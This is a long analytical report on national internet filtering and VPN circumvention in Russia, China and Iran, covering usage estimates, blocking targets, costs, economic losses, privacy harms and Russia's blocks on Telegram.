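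### Why some filters widened and others didn't

Filters expanded most easily where officials or courts could add a target without a new law. Roskomnadzor could do this once it controlled the devices in Russian networks. A British judge did it by ordering BT to reuse Cleanfeed, and Australian agencies did it under a section of the telecom law that did not specify a purpose. The British and Australian filters still grew far less than Russia's, partly because each new use had to get through a court hearing or risked public embarrassment if it went wrong.

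Most of the abandoned plans had to pass through a parliament, where opponents could see the text. Australia's filter lacked votes in the senate, and Germany's blocking law lost political support after it passed. Denmark's clause was dropped within weeks of becoming public. Industry helped defeat the Australian plan by adopting a voluntary filter, which made the compulsory one look unnecessary. Industry had less success in India, where VPN companies left rather than comply and the rule stayed in place. Cost does not seem to have decided any of these cases, perhaps because blocking a short list is cheap.

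Courts stopped the two laws that got furthest, but on grounds that might not protect VPNs in general. The judge in Utah objected to requiring websites to determine something they can't know. That reasoning would not directly apply to a state that blocked VPN servers on its own networks, because the block would require nothing of websites, although American judges would surely find other constitutional objections. The French council ruled on an age limit for social media, and its reasoning did not involve VPNs. No court in these cases has decided whether a democracy may block VPNs.

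Interest in restricting VPNs also depended on how many people the original rule affected. Few people want child abuse images, and possessing them is a serious crime, so governments could run a leaky blocklist for two decades with little pressure to close the gaps. Age checks affected millions of law-abiding adults. Six months after the British checks began, the House of Lords voted to keep VPNs from children. The government resisted, but within another six months it was considering card checks. Its broader ban on social media for under-16s has not yet started.

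## How much gets through?

National filters have no single leakage rate. Researchers can count the people who use a circumvention tool, the forbidden traffic that passes, the tools that still work, or the time and money a user has to spend, and these measures can differ widely. Suppose a regulator blocks nine VPNs out of ten and all their customers move to the tenth. The regulator has blocked 90% of the tools, but once the customers have switched, as many people use VPNs as before. If the tenth VPN then triples its price, the number of users may fall without any further blocking.

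Russia comes fairly close to this example, and it has the most recent data.

### Russia's 57 million VPN users

In September 2026 Human Rights Watch put the number of VPN users in Russia at about 57 million, or 40% of the population, without explaining its method. The percentage matches a telephone survey by the polling company Russian Field. According to Yuga.ru's *40% опрошенных россиян активно пользуются VPN* (2026), 40% of the 1,600 people surveyed between 15 and 22 April said they used VPNs. The 57 million may come from applying that share to the whole population, including children and people who are offline. OSW's *The Great Russian Firewall* (2025) counts 136 million Russians online, and 40% of those would be about 54 million.

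Other methods give estimates from 7 million to 66 million users. The low figure comes from the analytics company Sensor Tower, which found 7.3 million active users of the five most popular VPN apps at the end of 2025, as reported in Meduza's *Kommersant reports Russian users downloaded VPN apps 9.2 million times in March* (2026). It leaves out smaller apps and private servers. The high figure comes from the ZaTelekom project, which estimates users from the volume of search queries. CEPA, a Washington think tank, cites it for April 2026. People probably search for VPNs most when their own has stopped working, so this method could overcount during a wave of blocking.

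Surveys agree much better. The independent Levada Centre found that 36% of respondents were using VPNs in March 2026. Re: Russia's *The Second War with Telegram* raises this to 45% or more, based on its own judgement that some respondents may have hidden their use because officials were campaigning against VPNs at the time. A poll by the Anti-Corruption Foundation found that 13% of respondents didn't know what a VPN was and 42% knew but had never used one, so about 45% had at least tried one. Two in five adults is a reasonable summary, though it includes people who use a VPN only once a week.

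VPN use also varies widely by age. In the Russian Field survey, 61% of people aged 18 to 29 used a VPN, while almost half of those over 60 did not know what one was.

Download counts are a poor guide to how many people use VPNs. Russians downloaded VPN apps from Google Play 9.2 million times in March 2026, 14 times as often as a year earlier. But the share of people using VPNs had risen only six points since August 2024 in Russian Field's polls, and had not changed since early 2025 in Levada's. Most of the extra downloads must have come from people replacing blocked apps or collecting spares. *As Kremlin Cuts Off the Internet, VPNs Become a Way of Life* (The Moscow Times, 2026) cites a marketer in Sakha, in the Far East, who says she gets a new VPN about every six months, when the current one stops working. It also quotes Alexey Kozlyuk of the VPN Guild, who says that even Roskomnadzor has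 no count of users, since a regulator that could see every VPN connection could block them all.

### What happened after each wave of blocking

VPN use in Russia has grown in jumps after blocks on popular services. Novaya Gazeta Europe reported that 3.4% of the population downloaded a VPN in 2020, and almost a quarter did in the first half of 2022, when the authorities blocked Instagram, Facebook and Twitter. In Levada's polls, the share of people using VPNs then stayed near 25% until 2024. Re: Russia explains that much of the blocked content had moved to Telegram, which was still open, so most people had no urgent need for a VPN. The share reached 36% in early 2025, after the authorities slowed YouTube.

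*Kremlin Struggles to Solve a VPN Problem of Its Own Making* (Kolomychenko, 2026) argues that Russian officials had assumed since 2012 that few people would bother to evade the blocks. This was true while the blocked sites were obscure.

The blocked platforms lost users. Re: Russia describes a sharp initial drop each time, followed by stability or even renewed growth, but CEPA finds that platforms keep fewer users the longer a block lasts, although millions still visit at least once a month. The two accounts may differ because some audiences recover much better than others. Independent Russian news channels lost YouTube traffic as the authorities slowed the site further, then in 2026 recovered to slightly above their earlier level. The few pro-Kremlin channels left on YouTube lost more. When the authorities restricted Telegram, independent outlets lost 12–16% of their traffic and pro-government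 channels up to 40%, presumably because the independent outlets' readers already had VPNs.

All these surveys, and the 40% estimate for Russia, predate the attacks on VPN providers in the summer and autumn of 2026. No comparable survey has yet shown whether users came back again.

### The 92% target

No outsider has measured how much forbidden traffic gets past the TSPU devices, but overload is one known way through. Free Russia Forum's *Russia’s Ministry of Digital Development plans to expand the capacity* (2026) explains that a device switches to a bypass mode when it can't handle the volume, and lets traffic through unfiltered. Re: Russia adds that blocked services such as WhatsApp have come back intermittently and unpredictably for this reason. The ministry plans to raise capacity from 382 terabits per second in 2025 to 954 by 2030.

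Chinese filters, which researchers can test directly, vary just as much. The national QUIC filter missed few forbidden connections in one experiment, while Henan's firewall probably missed most.

Russia has an official target for blocking VPNs, set in a Roskomnadzor document on subsidies dated 13 January 2025, which Kolomychenko brought to public attention in May 2026. Meduza's *Роскомнадзор потребовал, чтобы «уровень эффективности» блокировок VPN достиг 92%* (2026) quotes the wording. By 31 December 2030, the General Radio Frequency Centre, which runs the TSPU equipment, must reach an average "effectiveness" of 92% in restricting access to circumvention tools using signatures, the traffic patterns that identify a protocol. Press reports, including one from Azatutyun, RFE/RL's Armenian service, usually describe the target as blocking 92% of VPN services by 2030.

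The document does not define effectiveness. Kolomychenko suggested that it might mean the share of VPNs in app stores, or even the share of Russians who don't use a VPN, which was roughly 60% in April. The mention of signatures also matters, because a well-disguised VPN has hardly any signature. The centre could perhaps block 92% of the protocols it recognises while most VPN users rely on ones it doesn't.

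Officials have proposed other numbers too. In 2024 the stated aim was to block 96% of civilian VPN traffic by 2030, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia Ramps Up Internet Censorship*. Govorit Moskva's *«Ъ»: в Минцифры предлагали добиться 95-процентной эффективности блокировки VPN* recounts that in October 2026 the press reported a 95% target in a draft national plan for AI, and the digital ministry replied that the current draft contained no such figure. Kolomychenko regards the 92% goal as ordinary bureaucratic procedure that lets an agency show it spent the money as intended, whatever the result. That seems right, and nobody could use any of these targets to check whether the filter works.

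Roskomnadzor's count of blocked VPN services has a similar weakness. www1.ru's *Roskomnadzor restricted access to 439 VPN services in Russia* (2026) also reports that the audience of the top five services grew from 247,000 to more than 6 million, though over an unclear period.

### What users pay in Russia

Blocking has made VPNs more expensive and more trouble to use. The share of VPN users in Russian Field's survey who paid for the service rose from 15% in August 2024 to 48% in April 2026. Free VPNs are easier to block because they are public and crowded. Paying is awkward because Visa and Mastercard have left Russia and mobile operators have had to stop customers from topping up Apple accounts through their phone bills. By late April, 116 VPN apps had disappeared from the Russian App Store.

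Skilled users keep several VPNs installed, but Human Rights Watch (2025) warned that all of them might fail on a given day. It also cited estimates that about half the population did not know how to use a VPN.

The charge that Shadayev wanted on foreign mobile data would raise the price further. In the spring of 2026 the Moscow Times put it at up to 150 roubles ($1.80) a gigabyte, and CEPA says the government postponed it until after the September elections. CNews, a Russian technology site, reported in October that the ministry had returned to the idea, with the charge starting above 50 gigabytes instead of 15. Under the spring version, downloading a 100-gigabyte file over a phone connection would add about $150. The charge would not affect home broadband.

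### China: people who don't try

Estimates of VPN use in China vary even more than in Russia. Harvard's Berkman Center estimated in its *2010 Circumvention Tool Usage Report* that no more than 3% of internet users in heavily filtered countries used circumvention tools, and probably far fewer. A 2015 survey by the political scientist Margaret Roberts put the share at about 5% of urban residents. But in 2017 the market research company GlobalWebIndex found that roughly 30% of Chinese internet users had used a VPN in the previous month. GlobalWebIndex surveys people online, leaves out those over 64, and counts VPNs used for any purpose, including work. But people may be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they evade censorship. The true figure could be anywhere in this range, and has probably changed since, because the state has made VPNs harder to get.

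There is much better evidence about why people don't use VPNs. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Yuyu Chen and David Yang, 2019) describes a field experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing. Starting in late 2015, Chen and Yang gave some of the students free access to a circumvention tool and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half of those given the tool never activated it, and almost none of those who activated it spent any time on blocked foreign news sites. Price and difficulty of access can't explain this, because the students already had the tool for free.

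For a few months, Chen and Yang also paid some students for correct answers to quizzes about news that foreign sites covered. These students began to read foreign news and kept reading it after the payments stopped. They learned more about censored events, trusted the government less, became more pessimistic about the economy and were more likely to plan to leave China. So the low demand could change. The students seem to have underestimated what the blocked sites would offer them, partly because the sites had been blocked for most of their lives.

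The experiment concerned political news, so its result may not apply to people who want a particular film, game or program and already know what is missing. Students in Beijing are better educated and more at ease with technology than most Chinese people, so the general population might have used the tool even less.

William Hobbs and Roberts studied the opposite situation, in which a state suddenly blocks something people already use. China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during mass protests in Hong Kong. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) uses app rankings, Wikipedia page views and social media activity to show how users responded. Roughly half of the Instagram users they could track in China stopped posting. But millions of people got a VPN, and one VPN app rose from obscurity to near the top of China's iPhone charts overnight.

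A VPN opens every blocked site at once. Many new VPN users went on to join Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked for years. Some began reading blocked political pages on Wikipedia and following Chinese activists, although they had shown no interest in politics before. The Instagram block therefore reduced use of Instagram but increased use of sites that older blocks had hidden.

Roberts builds a wider argument on these results in *Censored* (2018). She distinguishes fear of punishment from what she calls friction, the extra time, money or effort it takes to reach blocked information. Most people have only a mild interest in any piece of information, so a little friction is enough to send them to a substitute, often without their noticing that anyone has steered them. When her survey asked people why they didn't get around the firewall, they mostly answered that they had no reason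 to, didn't know how or found it a bother. Few mentioned the law. Roberts thinks a leaky filter may suit the government better than a perfect one, because the people who care most can get through and so have less cause to protest, while everyone else stays behind the firewall.

She also says that friction does little when people urgently want something, as in a crisis, or when the state blocks something they use habitually. Russia has done this repeatedly, with Instagram, YouTube, WhatsApp and Telegram, and it has no substitute as good as WeChat or Douyin. This, more than any difference in equipment, is probably the main reason why far more Russians than Chinese seem to have learned to use a VPN.

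In both countries, the filters change what typical users do far more than what determined users can do. Most Chinese people don't visit Twitter, though a patient student can with a VPN that costs a few dollars a month. But VPNs in both countries could still reach the outside internet, so Iran's 2026 shutdown is a harder test of what determined users can do.

### Iran's shutdown as a test

Before 2026, Iran's filter blocked nearly all the large foreign platforms but stopped very few people from using them. Iranian trade groups and officials cited figures that put VPN use above 80% of internet users. The methods behind these figures are often unclear, but nobody seriously disputes that VPNs were part of everyday life.

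The cut that began on 28 February changed this. For *The Right to Internet*, Filterwatch interviewed 16 adults and four adolescents in several cities and asked the adults how many people around them were still connected. One said about 40% and another said 20%. Others thought it was nearer 10%, including a trader in Tehran who counted three people out of 30. These are impressions of friends and relatives, and Filterwatch chose its interviewees for variety rather than as a representative sample. Even the highest estimate implies a very large fall in the share of people connected.

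Much of the restriction came from price. Interviewees reported paying between $0.88 and $17.65 for a gigabyte through a VPN, when the minimum wage was about $0.48 an hour. A gigabyte therefore cost a minimum-wage worker between about two hours' pay and most of a week's. Euronews' *Tehran's tiered internet leaves most Iranians in the dark 82 days on* (2026) reports a typical price of about 500,000 tomans (roughly $3) a gigabyte, compared with 40,000 for the state's Internet Pro plan. One café owner who did not qualify for the plan was spending 15 million tomans a month for a gigabyte a day.

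The twelvefold difference is slightly misleading because Internet Pro typically gave access to no more than ten foreign platforms, according to Euronews, while a working VPN could open anything. At 500,000 tomans a gigabyte, a 100-gigabyte file would have cost about $290, if the connection held long enough to finish the download.

VPNs bought during the shutdown often did not work. Filterwatch's interviewees complained about dropped connections and fraudulent sellers even more than about prices, according to one of them. A trader who bought a VPN after several days offline said that most of the time it didn't work at all. An engineer who worked remotely for an Australian company bought an expensive one to send his reports over Telegram and still could not reliably upload the files. Remote workers lost foreign contracts, and some people could carry on only because a foreign employer paid.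 The shutdown badly limited what even determined people with money at stake could do.

So typical and determined users still differed in Iran, but by less. Most people gave up and turned to satellite television, phone calls and domestic apps. A minority stayed online through slow, costly and unreliable connections. VPNs were useless during the first days of the January cut, when almost no traffic crossed the border. Iran had to cut off nearly everyone else for 88 days to restrict its determined users this much.

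Starlink, the satellite internet service, bypasses Iran's networks, but fear limited its use. Almost all the interviewees saw it as a possible solution, though they also spoke of prosecution, confiscation and neighbours informing on one another. One programmer said owners didn't even tell their parents or siblings.

Typical users also affect what determined users do. One interviewee's brother always had a working VPN but used the domestic messaging apps anyway, because the people he needed to reach no longer had VPNs. But downloading a file doesn't depend on anyone else being online, and it can be done in pieces. One office worker in Tehran kept a mental list of things to do whenever the connection briefly returned. A download that can resume after an interruption suits such moments much better than a video call or a day's remote work.

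## What does national filtering cost?

Russia publishes enough of its budget to show roughly what a national filter costs to run. The General Radio Frequency Centre operates the TSPU devices and receives a yearly subsidy for ASBI, the central system that controls them. Радио Свобода's *Роскомнадзор поставил задачу заблокировать 92% VPN к 2030 году* puts the 2026 subsidy at 20 billion roubles. In October the government's draft budget proposed almost the same amount for each of the next three years, a total of close to 60 billion. TechRadar's *Russia to double internet censorship budget in 2027* converts the 2027 share to about $235 million. With 136 million Russians online, that is about $1.70 per user per year.

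The budget doubled only relative to earlier plans, though many reports said simply that it had doubled. According to the security news site SecurityLab, spending was due to fall to just under 10 billion roubles a year in 2027 under the existing budget. Officials may have seen 2026 as a one-off upgrade, and they now expect to keep spending at the 2026 level. CNews' *Роскомнадзор получит 59 миллиардов, чтобы усилить блокировки запрещенных сайтов* (2024) reported that they planned to spend 59 billion roubles on modernising the equipment by 2030. Under the new draft, they would spend about the same amount in three years.

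Part of the increase comes from rising prices for computer parts. Nikita Tsaplin, who runs the hosting company RUVDS, told CNews that memory prices had doubled in 2026 and the price of solid-state drives had tripled. A source close to the digital ministry blamed the worldwide AI boom for the rise in chip prices. The filter also has to handle growing traffic, which by some estimates rose 20% on fixed networks in the first half of 2026, and older TSPU devices need replacing.

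According to press reports in November, Roskomnadzor had spent 2.27 billion roubles (about $27 million) on its machine-learning filter. Mediasat, a telecoms news site relaying Forbes Russia, says the filter is built into ASBI, so it adds to the TSPU devices rather than replacing them. The same programme sets aside 10.2 billion roubles in 2026 for installing and upgrading TSPU. Dmitry Kuteinikov of the internet freedom group RKS Global thinks the filter estimates how likely a connection is to be a VPN from the size and timing of its packets, the connection's duration and the company that hosts the server. If he is right, Russia spent far less on improving VPN detection than it spends on the hardware that applies the rules to everyone's traffic. Alexey Lukatsky of the security company Positive Technologies warned that the software could become a bottleneck at modern network speeds.

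Supporting circumvention costs much less than filtering. Between 2015 and 2021 the US government gave three developers of circumvention tools at least $4.8 million, and it later almost doubled that amount, according to a Reuters investigation that CNews cites. Russia plans to spend about 25 times the larger sum on filtering in 2027 alone. But the American figure excludes what users pay for their own VPNs.

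Internet providers and other private companies bear some of the cost. The 2019 law promised that providers would get TSPU free of charge, but in 2020 Коммерсантъ reported that Roskomnadzor was making providers in the southern region of Krasnodar install it at their own expense. One industry consultant calculated that a small operator in the far north might have to pay up to 300,000 roubles a month just to rent the extra line capacity. The spring 2026 order to turn away VPN users also imposed costs on private companies. In bne IntelliNews' *Russia's VPN crackdown disrupts banks, marketplaces and government services* (2026), the head of a security firm says that building and running a detection system could cost a company tens of millions of roubles a month.

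China does not publish a budget for the Great Firewall. Ryan Fedasiuk's *Buying Silence* (2021), written for the Jamestown Foundation, estimated that the country spends about $6.6 billion a year on internet censorship. Much of that pays for monitoring and removing posts on Chinese platforms, so the total is a poor guide to the cost of the equipment at the border.

### Iran's forty million dollars a day

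Lost business usually costs a country far more than the filtering equipment does. The most detailed estimates come from Iran, which cut off the foreign internet for most of January 2026 and again for 88 days from the end of February. *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026), by the Persian-language fact-checking group Factnameh, starts with the International Monetary Fund's figure for Iran's yearly output, $371.2 billion, or about $1,016 million a day. It multiplies this by 4%, the digital economy's approximate share of output according to a deputy communications minister, to estimate a loss of $40.64 million a day. By mid-April Iran had been cut off for 66 days in the year, so the total had passed $2.5 billion.

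Other estimates are similar. *Why Iran can't afford to shut down the internet forever* (Conduit, 2026) quotes one for the January cut from the monitoring company NetBlocks. The communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, gave two figures in tomans that month, and Afshin Kolahi of the Chamber of Commerce gave two more in April.

| Estimate | Cost per day | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Factnameh | $40.6 million | The whole output of the digital economy |
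| NetBlocks | More than $37 million | A model built on national statistics |
| Ministry, narrow | About $4 million | The "core" of the digital economy |
| Ministry, wide | $32–38 million, depending on the exchange rate | The whole digital economy and side effects |
| Kolahi, direct | $30–40 million | Direct damage, method not given |
| Kolahi, total | $70–80 million | Direct and indirect damage |

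Four of the six figures lie between $30 million and $41 million, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. NetBlocks, like Factnameh, multiplies national statistics by the length of the cut, so the two share some assumptions. The ministry reached its larger figure by including indirect damage, while Kolahi reached about the same figure without it, so both can be right only if there was little or no indirect damage.

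Factnameh's method assumes that the digital economy produced nothing while the foreign internet was down. This overstates the loss from the second cut, when bank apps and ride-hailing still worked on the domestic network. Some customers also only delayed their purchases. But the method leaves out businesses that use the internet without belonging to the digital economy. One advertising executive estimated that more than 90% of publishers had lost at least 70% of their revenue. The 4% share is also a problem because it had recently fallen from 4.72%, which would give $48 million a day in the same formula. Earlier disruptions may have caused the fall, in which case repeated shutdowns make each new one look cheaper because the sector has already shrunk.

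Direct damage means the sales that online businesses lose. Indirect damage means losses to their suppliers, to shops that advertise online and to offices that can't reach a foreign client. Kolahi assumed that the indirect damage was as large as the direct. Factnameh thought this plausible from news reports but said that nobody had the information to calculate it, so the $70–80 million figure is a rule of thumb. None of the estimates includes the damage that continues after the connection comes back, such as closed shops, emigration and investors who stay away.

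Estimates for the whole period are also inconsistent. Euronews reported that Abbas Ashtiani of the national IT guild put the loss at $30–35 million a day and about $1 billion over the first 50 days, but 50 days at that daily rate would come to at least $1.5 billion. A former newspaper editor told Euronews that businesses had lost 16.3 trillion tomans in profits by mid-May, about €181 million at the official rate. His figure is much lower partly because it covers only profits, which are a small part of what businesses produce.

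All of these estimates describe a shutdown, and a blocklist costs much less per day. Conduit cites a report that blocking Instagram, together with periodic disruptions, cost Iran $1.6 billion over the 17 months after the 2022 protests. That is about $3 million a day, less than a tenth of the usual estimate for a full shutdown. It is still a lot for one platform, because so much Iranian trade went through Instagram. An estimated 83% of the country's online businesses sold through social media such as Instagram, WhatsApp and Telegram.

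The losses also turned some of the state's partners against the policy. Six weeks into the 2022 protests, the chief executive of the mobile operator RighTel wrote in an open letter to the communications minister that his company had met the government's security requirements, that the restrictions were crippling it, and that it might have to leave the market without compensation. Other operators made similar complaints in private letters that later leaked.

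Estimates for Russia are rougher. According to bne IntelliNews, the VPN review site Top10VPN estimated that Russia's internet restrictions cost about $11.9 billion in 2025, roughly 50 times the filtering subsidy planned for 2027. Estimated losses from internet outages in April 2026 ranged from 7.2 billion to 26 billion roubles a day. Both figures cover restrictions of every kind, including the mobile shutdowns that the authorities justify by citing drone attacks. Nobody seems to have estimated the cost of blocking VPNs separately.

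### Banks, shops and VPN blocking in Russia

Russia's digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, announced new measures against VPNs on 30 March 2026. Four days later, on the morning of 3 April, customers of several large Russian banks could not transfer money, withdraw cash or pay by card for two to three hours. Long queues formed at shops and petrol stations that could take only cash, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's banks face major service outages amid internet crackdown*. Moscow's metro let passengers through free to avoid crowding (Observator News' *Cum au rămas ruşii fără bani timp de câteva ore*).

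The cause is still in dispute. Natalya Kaspersky, a co-founder of the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, wrote the next morning that Roskomnadzor had brought down half the services on the Russian internet in its fight against VPNs. Meduza reports that by evening she had apologised after speaking to the regulator's head, Andrei Lipov, who blamed Sberbank's services. The central bank's payment system also reported a technical failure at one of the banks. Pavel Durov, the founder of Telegram, blamed the VPN blocking, and Bloomberg's *Russia's VPN crackdown caused bank outage, says Telegram founder* cites unnamed industry sources who suspected that the filters had overloaded.

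One weakness of the overload theory is that overloaded TSPU devices let traffic through unfiltered, which would make banned sites reappear but should not cut off a bank. A wrong entry on a list of blocked addresses would explain the failure better, and one Telegram news channel reported such an error. An expert from RKS Global said that nobody could settle the cause without information from inside the system. Roskomnadzor made the cause harder to establish by ordering news outlets and Telegram channels to delete reports that blamed the VPN campaign. Forbes Russia was among those that complied.

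The authorities caused the next disruption on purpose. From 15 April the largest Russian platforms began turning away customers who were using a VPN, as the ministry had demanded. Bne IntelliNews reports that this affected banks first, then the marketplaces Wildberries and Ozon, where product pages failed to load. It also affected Yandex's taxi and grocery services, the state services portal and medical booking. The customers were trying to deal lawfully with Russian companies, and using a VPN was lawful too.

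In Novosibirsk, Russia's third-largest city, residents had trouble with banking apps, cash machines and card terminals in early April. Lolita Piven, a specialist at the company IT-Balance, said that a filtering test at the city's main communications hub had slowed nearly all traffic. A fibre-optic cable on a nearby highway also broke around that time, so the test can't account for all of the disruption. Piven said that, in general, the filters sometimes restrict ordinary traffic because it behaves like the traffic they are meant to stop. Filters therefore risk blocking more ordinary traffic as VPNs get better at disguising themselves.

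This problem continued after the spring. Antipov reports that the broken connections the Red Atlas project found on MTS in late November included some to servers that deliver files for Apple and Microsoft. Kuteinikov expects the machine-learning filter to block corporate VPNs and cloud services by mistake. Roskomnadzor gives no warning before it blocks a connection. Because it does not disclose its criteria and needs no court order, a company that loses its connection can hardly find out why or get the block lifted. According to Meduza's account of the autumn's plans, the government also wants the FSB to closely supervise companies' internal networks (*Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet*, 2026).

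By June, people in Russia were using cash and paper maps again. According to a photo caption in The Irish Times' *‘Nothing works’* (2026), the restrictions had drawn complaints from regional governors and pro-war reporters, who rarely criticise the state.

### What China's firms and researchers lost

China's filtering is permanent, so researchers cannot compare it with normal weeks before and after. They have instead studied moments when a particular service disappeared, most often Google's withdrawal. In 2010 Google stopped censoring its results and sent users in mainland China to its Hong Kong site, which the firewall made unreliable. China blocked Google's services almost completely in 2014.

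Before the withdrawal, *Nature* asked scientists in China how losing Google would affect them. Of the 784 who replied, 84% said it would hamper their research somewhat or significantly, and 78% said it would affect their work with colleagues abroad (Jane Qiu's *A land without Google?*, 2010). These were predictions by people who chose to answer. Many of them could presumably switch to another search engine or use a university VPN.

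*Internet searching and stock price crash risk* (Yongxin Xu, Yuhao Xuan and Gaoping Zheng, 2021) estimates how Google's departure from China affected the risk of sudden crashes in share prices. It compares Chinese listed companies that people had searched for heavily on Google with companies they had searched for less, since everything else that changed in China that year affected both groups. Crash risk rose by 19% for the heavily searched companies, probably because investors lost more of their usual way of checking on them, so managers could hide bad news for longer and more of it came out at once. The study measures only investors' loss of information, which is one part of what Google provided, and its result can't be converted into a share of national output.

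Research on invention has reached a similar conclusion. *Shadow of the Great Firewall* (2020), by Yanfeng Zheng and Qinyu Wang, finds that after China blocked Google in 2014, patents by inventors in mainland China drew on a narrower range of earlier technology than patents by inventors in nearby places where Google still worked. This fits the idea that search engines help people most when they look outside their own field. Nearby economies also differ from the mainland in many other ways, so this comparison is less reliable than the one between companies on the same stock market.

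In a European Chamber of Commerce survey in early 2015, 86% of member companies said that China's firewall was hurting their business by blocking sites and tools, and 13% had put off or ruled out research investment in China. Business groups have an interest in making such complaints, and the survey did not measure how much money the companies lost.

The usual reply is that China gained more than it lost, because the firewall gave Chinese internet companies a market of hundreds of millions of people, free of American competition. The US Trade Representative listed it as a trade barrier in 2016. Chinese platforms grew very large behind the firewall, and now employ many people and pay taxes that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

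It is unclear how much of this growth came from the firewall. Baidu had a much larger share of searches than Google before 2010. Alibaba's Taobao beat eBay in the mid-2000s without any block, and WeChat became China's main messaging app years before the state blocked WhatsApp in 2017. Protection probably mattered more for video and social media, since China blocked YouTube, Facebook and Twitter in 2009, when these markets were still young. Other countries would struggle to repeat even this gain. Iran also blocked foreign platforms, but its market is much smaller and its people already depended on Instagram.

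A protected company also has less reason to treat its users well. In 2016 a student named Wei Zexi died of cancer after paying for an ineffective treatment at a hospital he had found through Baidu. Investigators concluded that paid listings had influenced his choice and ordered Baidu to change how it displayed them. Google also sells advertisements, so this might have happened without the firewall, but users who distrusted Baidu had lost access to its strongest rival.

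### Privacy, safety and news

Filtering requires the state or its contractors to inspect traffic that they would otherwise only carry. Even equipment that stores nothing has to read the names of the sites people request and check whether their connections look suspicious. Attempts to find VPN users extend this monitoring to shops, banks and hosting companies. According to Antipov, Russian hosting companies began to demand more identification from customers and close some accounts in autumn 2026. TechRadar reports that a package of laws under discussion would require them to check what each customer wants a server for.

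People who look for a way round the filter often can't judge what they install. A dishonest VPN company can see everything the internet provider could otherwise have seen. *An Analysis of the Privacy and Security Risks of Android VPN Permission-enabled Apps* (Ikram et al., 2016) examined 283 Android VPN apps. Antivirus scanners flagged 38% of them for signs of malware, and 18% did not encrypt traffic. The apps have changed since then, but each time a state blocks the well-known services, their customers have to choose among less familiar ones. The Russian market for servers also attracts fraud. Antipov cites 379 complaints of suspected fraud in October 2026, up from 131 in August. Most came from one community of buyers and sellers, and the police have not confirmed them.

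Punishment is uneven. China has imprisoned people who sold VPNs but usually does no more than fine users, and bne IntelliNews says that Russia has seldom applied its fines for searching for extremist material. A rarely used law can still affect many people, because nobody knows who will be punished next. *Internet censorship and freedom of religion or belief*, by Victoria Arnold of Forum 18, a group that monitors religious freedom, describes this effect in Russia. The authorities have blocked Ukrainian religious sites, religious arguments against the war and news of prosecuted believers, and people have become more reluctant to publish similar material.

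National filtering does the most harm when a state uses it to hide its own violence. Iran cut the country off from the internet on 8 January 2026 while security forces were suppressing protests. By 14 January, Conduit notes, the government had acknowledged at least 2,000 deaths. People inside Iran could not see what was happening outside their own neighbourhoods, and journalists and relatives abroad could not easily find out. Factnameh argues that the later wartime shutdown also helped the state control accounts of the war, because officials and approved users stayed online while almost all those who might have contradicted them were cut off.

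## Has filtering kept software or AI models out of a country?

Most studies of filtering are about whether people can still read foreign news or post on a foreign platform. No state seems to have tried to use filtering to keep out a particular set of AI model weights. The nearest cases involve a messaging app, the VPN apps people use to reach it, and two websites where programmers get code and AI models.

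### Telegram in Russia

In April 2018 a Moscow court ordered internet providers to block Telegram, which had refused to give the FSB the means to decrypt users' messages. The providers blocked Telegram's IP addresses, so it moved to addresses rented from Amazon and Google. Roskomnadzor then blocked more than 15 million of the two companies' addresses within days. Online shops, games and other services hosted in the same clouds stopped working, while Telegram mostly stayed up.

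Roskomnadzor also asked Apple to remove Telegram from its Russian app store. Apple left it there, but Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, said Apple held back the app's updates worldwide for about six weeks. In June 2020 Roskomnadzor lifted the block, citing Durov's willingness to help fight terrorism and extremism. By then the government's coronavirus headquarters was running a Telegram channel. Durov estimated that Telegram had at least 30 million users in Russia, roughly double the usual estimates from before the block.

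Russia's second attempt came in stages. According to Kommersant's *Новый app развития* (2026), the authorities blocked voice calls on Telegram and WhatsApp in August 2025, confirmed wider restrictions in October, and slowed Telegram further in February 2026. OSW's *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (2026) reports that Telegram's availability without a VPN (presumably the share of test connections that succeeded) fell to a record low of 5% in the first ten days of April.

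The TSPU devices made most of the difference, because they can recognise Telegram's traffic wherever its servers are. In 2018 the filter could only match addresses, so Telegram could hide among a cloud company's other customers. The state also had a replacement ready, the Kremlin-promoted messaging app Max, and it restricted WhatsApp at the same time, so Telegram's users could not simply move to its main rival. Some tried Asian apps instead, but OSW's figures for the Turkish, Korean and Chinese ones add up to only about 3.3 million users, even after a 60% jump in March.

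VPN use had also grown in Russia. It was fairly unusual in 2018, but about two in five adults used a VPN by the spring of 2026, so millions could still reach Telegram even though almost nobody could connect to it directly. Several companies have counted Telegram's Russian users, and their figures differ.

| Date | Counted by | Monthly users | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Mediascope | 66.6 million | 40.6 million |
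| March 2025 | Mediascope | 90.5 million | 68.2 million |
| February 2026 | Mediascope | 95.7 million | 80 million |
| March 2026 | Mediascope | 94.3 million | 72.2 million |
| May 2026 | Rodnaya Rech | Not given | 40.25 million |
| Summer 2026 | CloudBuying | 75.7 million | 28.7% of people over 12 |
| September 2026 | Digital Budget (Android only) | 114 million | Not given |

The Mediascope figures come from Mail.ru's *Россияне стали проводить меньше времени в Telegram на фоне замедления* (2026), which also reports that the average user's time on the app fell from 44 minutes a day in February to 34 in March. Daily use kept falling after the April block. Коммерсантъ published figures from the advertising group Rodnaya Rech showing that daily use fell by almost half between January and May. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Две трети рекламодателей сохранят приоритет Telegram до конца года* (2026) gives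 CloudBuying's estimate that daily use fell by a similar proportion over a year. Monthly use fell by only 17% in the same estimate, so most people still used the app, though much less often.

Digital Budget's latest estimate is that Telegram's audience grew by 26% in the year to September, from 91 million to 114 million. The new total is implausibly high as a count of people, because it covers only Android phones and Mediascope found that 83.6 million people used Google Play, the main Android app store, in the same month. Digital Budget may be counting devices, or scaling up from a sample that VPN use distorts. Its figures are more useful for comparing apps, and they show that WhatsApp lost 30% of its Android users over the same year. They are hard to check against Mediascope's, because Kommersant found in early October that Mediascope's audience figures for messaging apps had disappeared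 from its website.

Telegram is still blocked, but advertisers have stayed. CloudBuying counted 1.13 million labelled advertisements a month in the first half of 2026, slightly more than the 2025 average. The competition authority declared such advertising illegal in March but postponed penalties until at least the end of the year.

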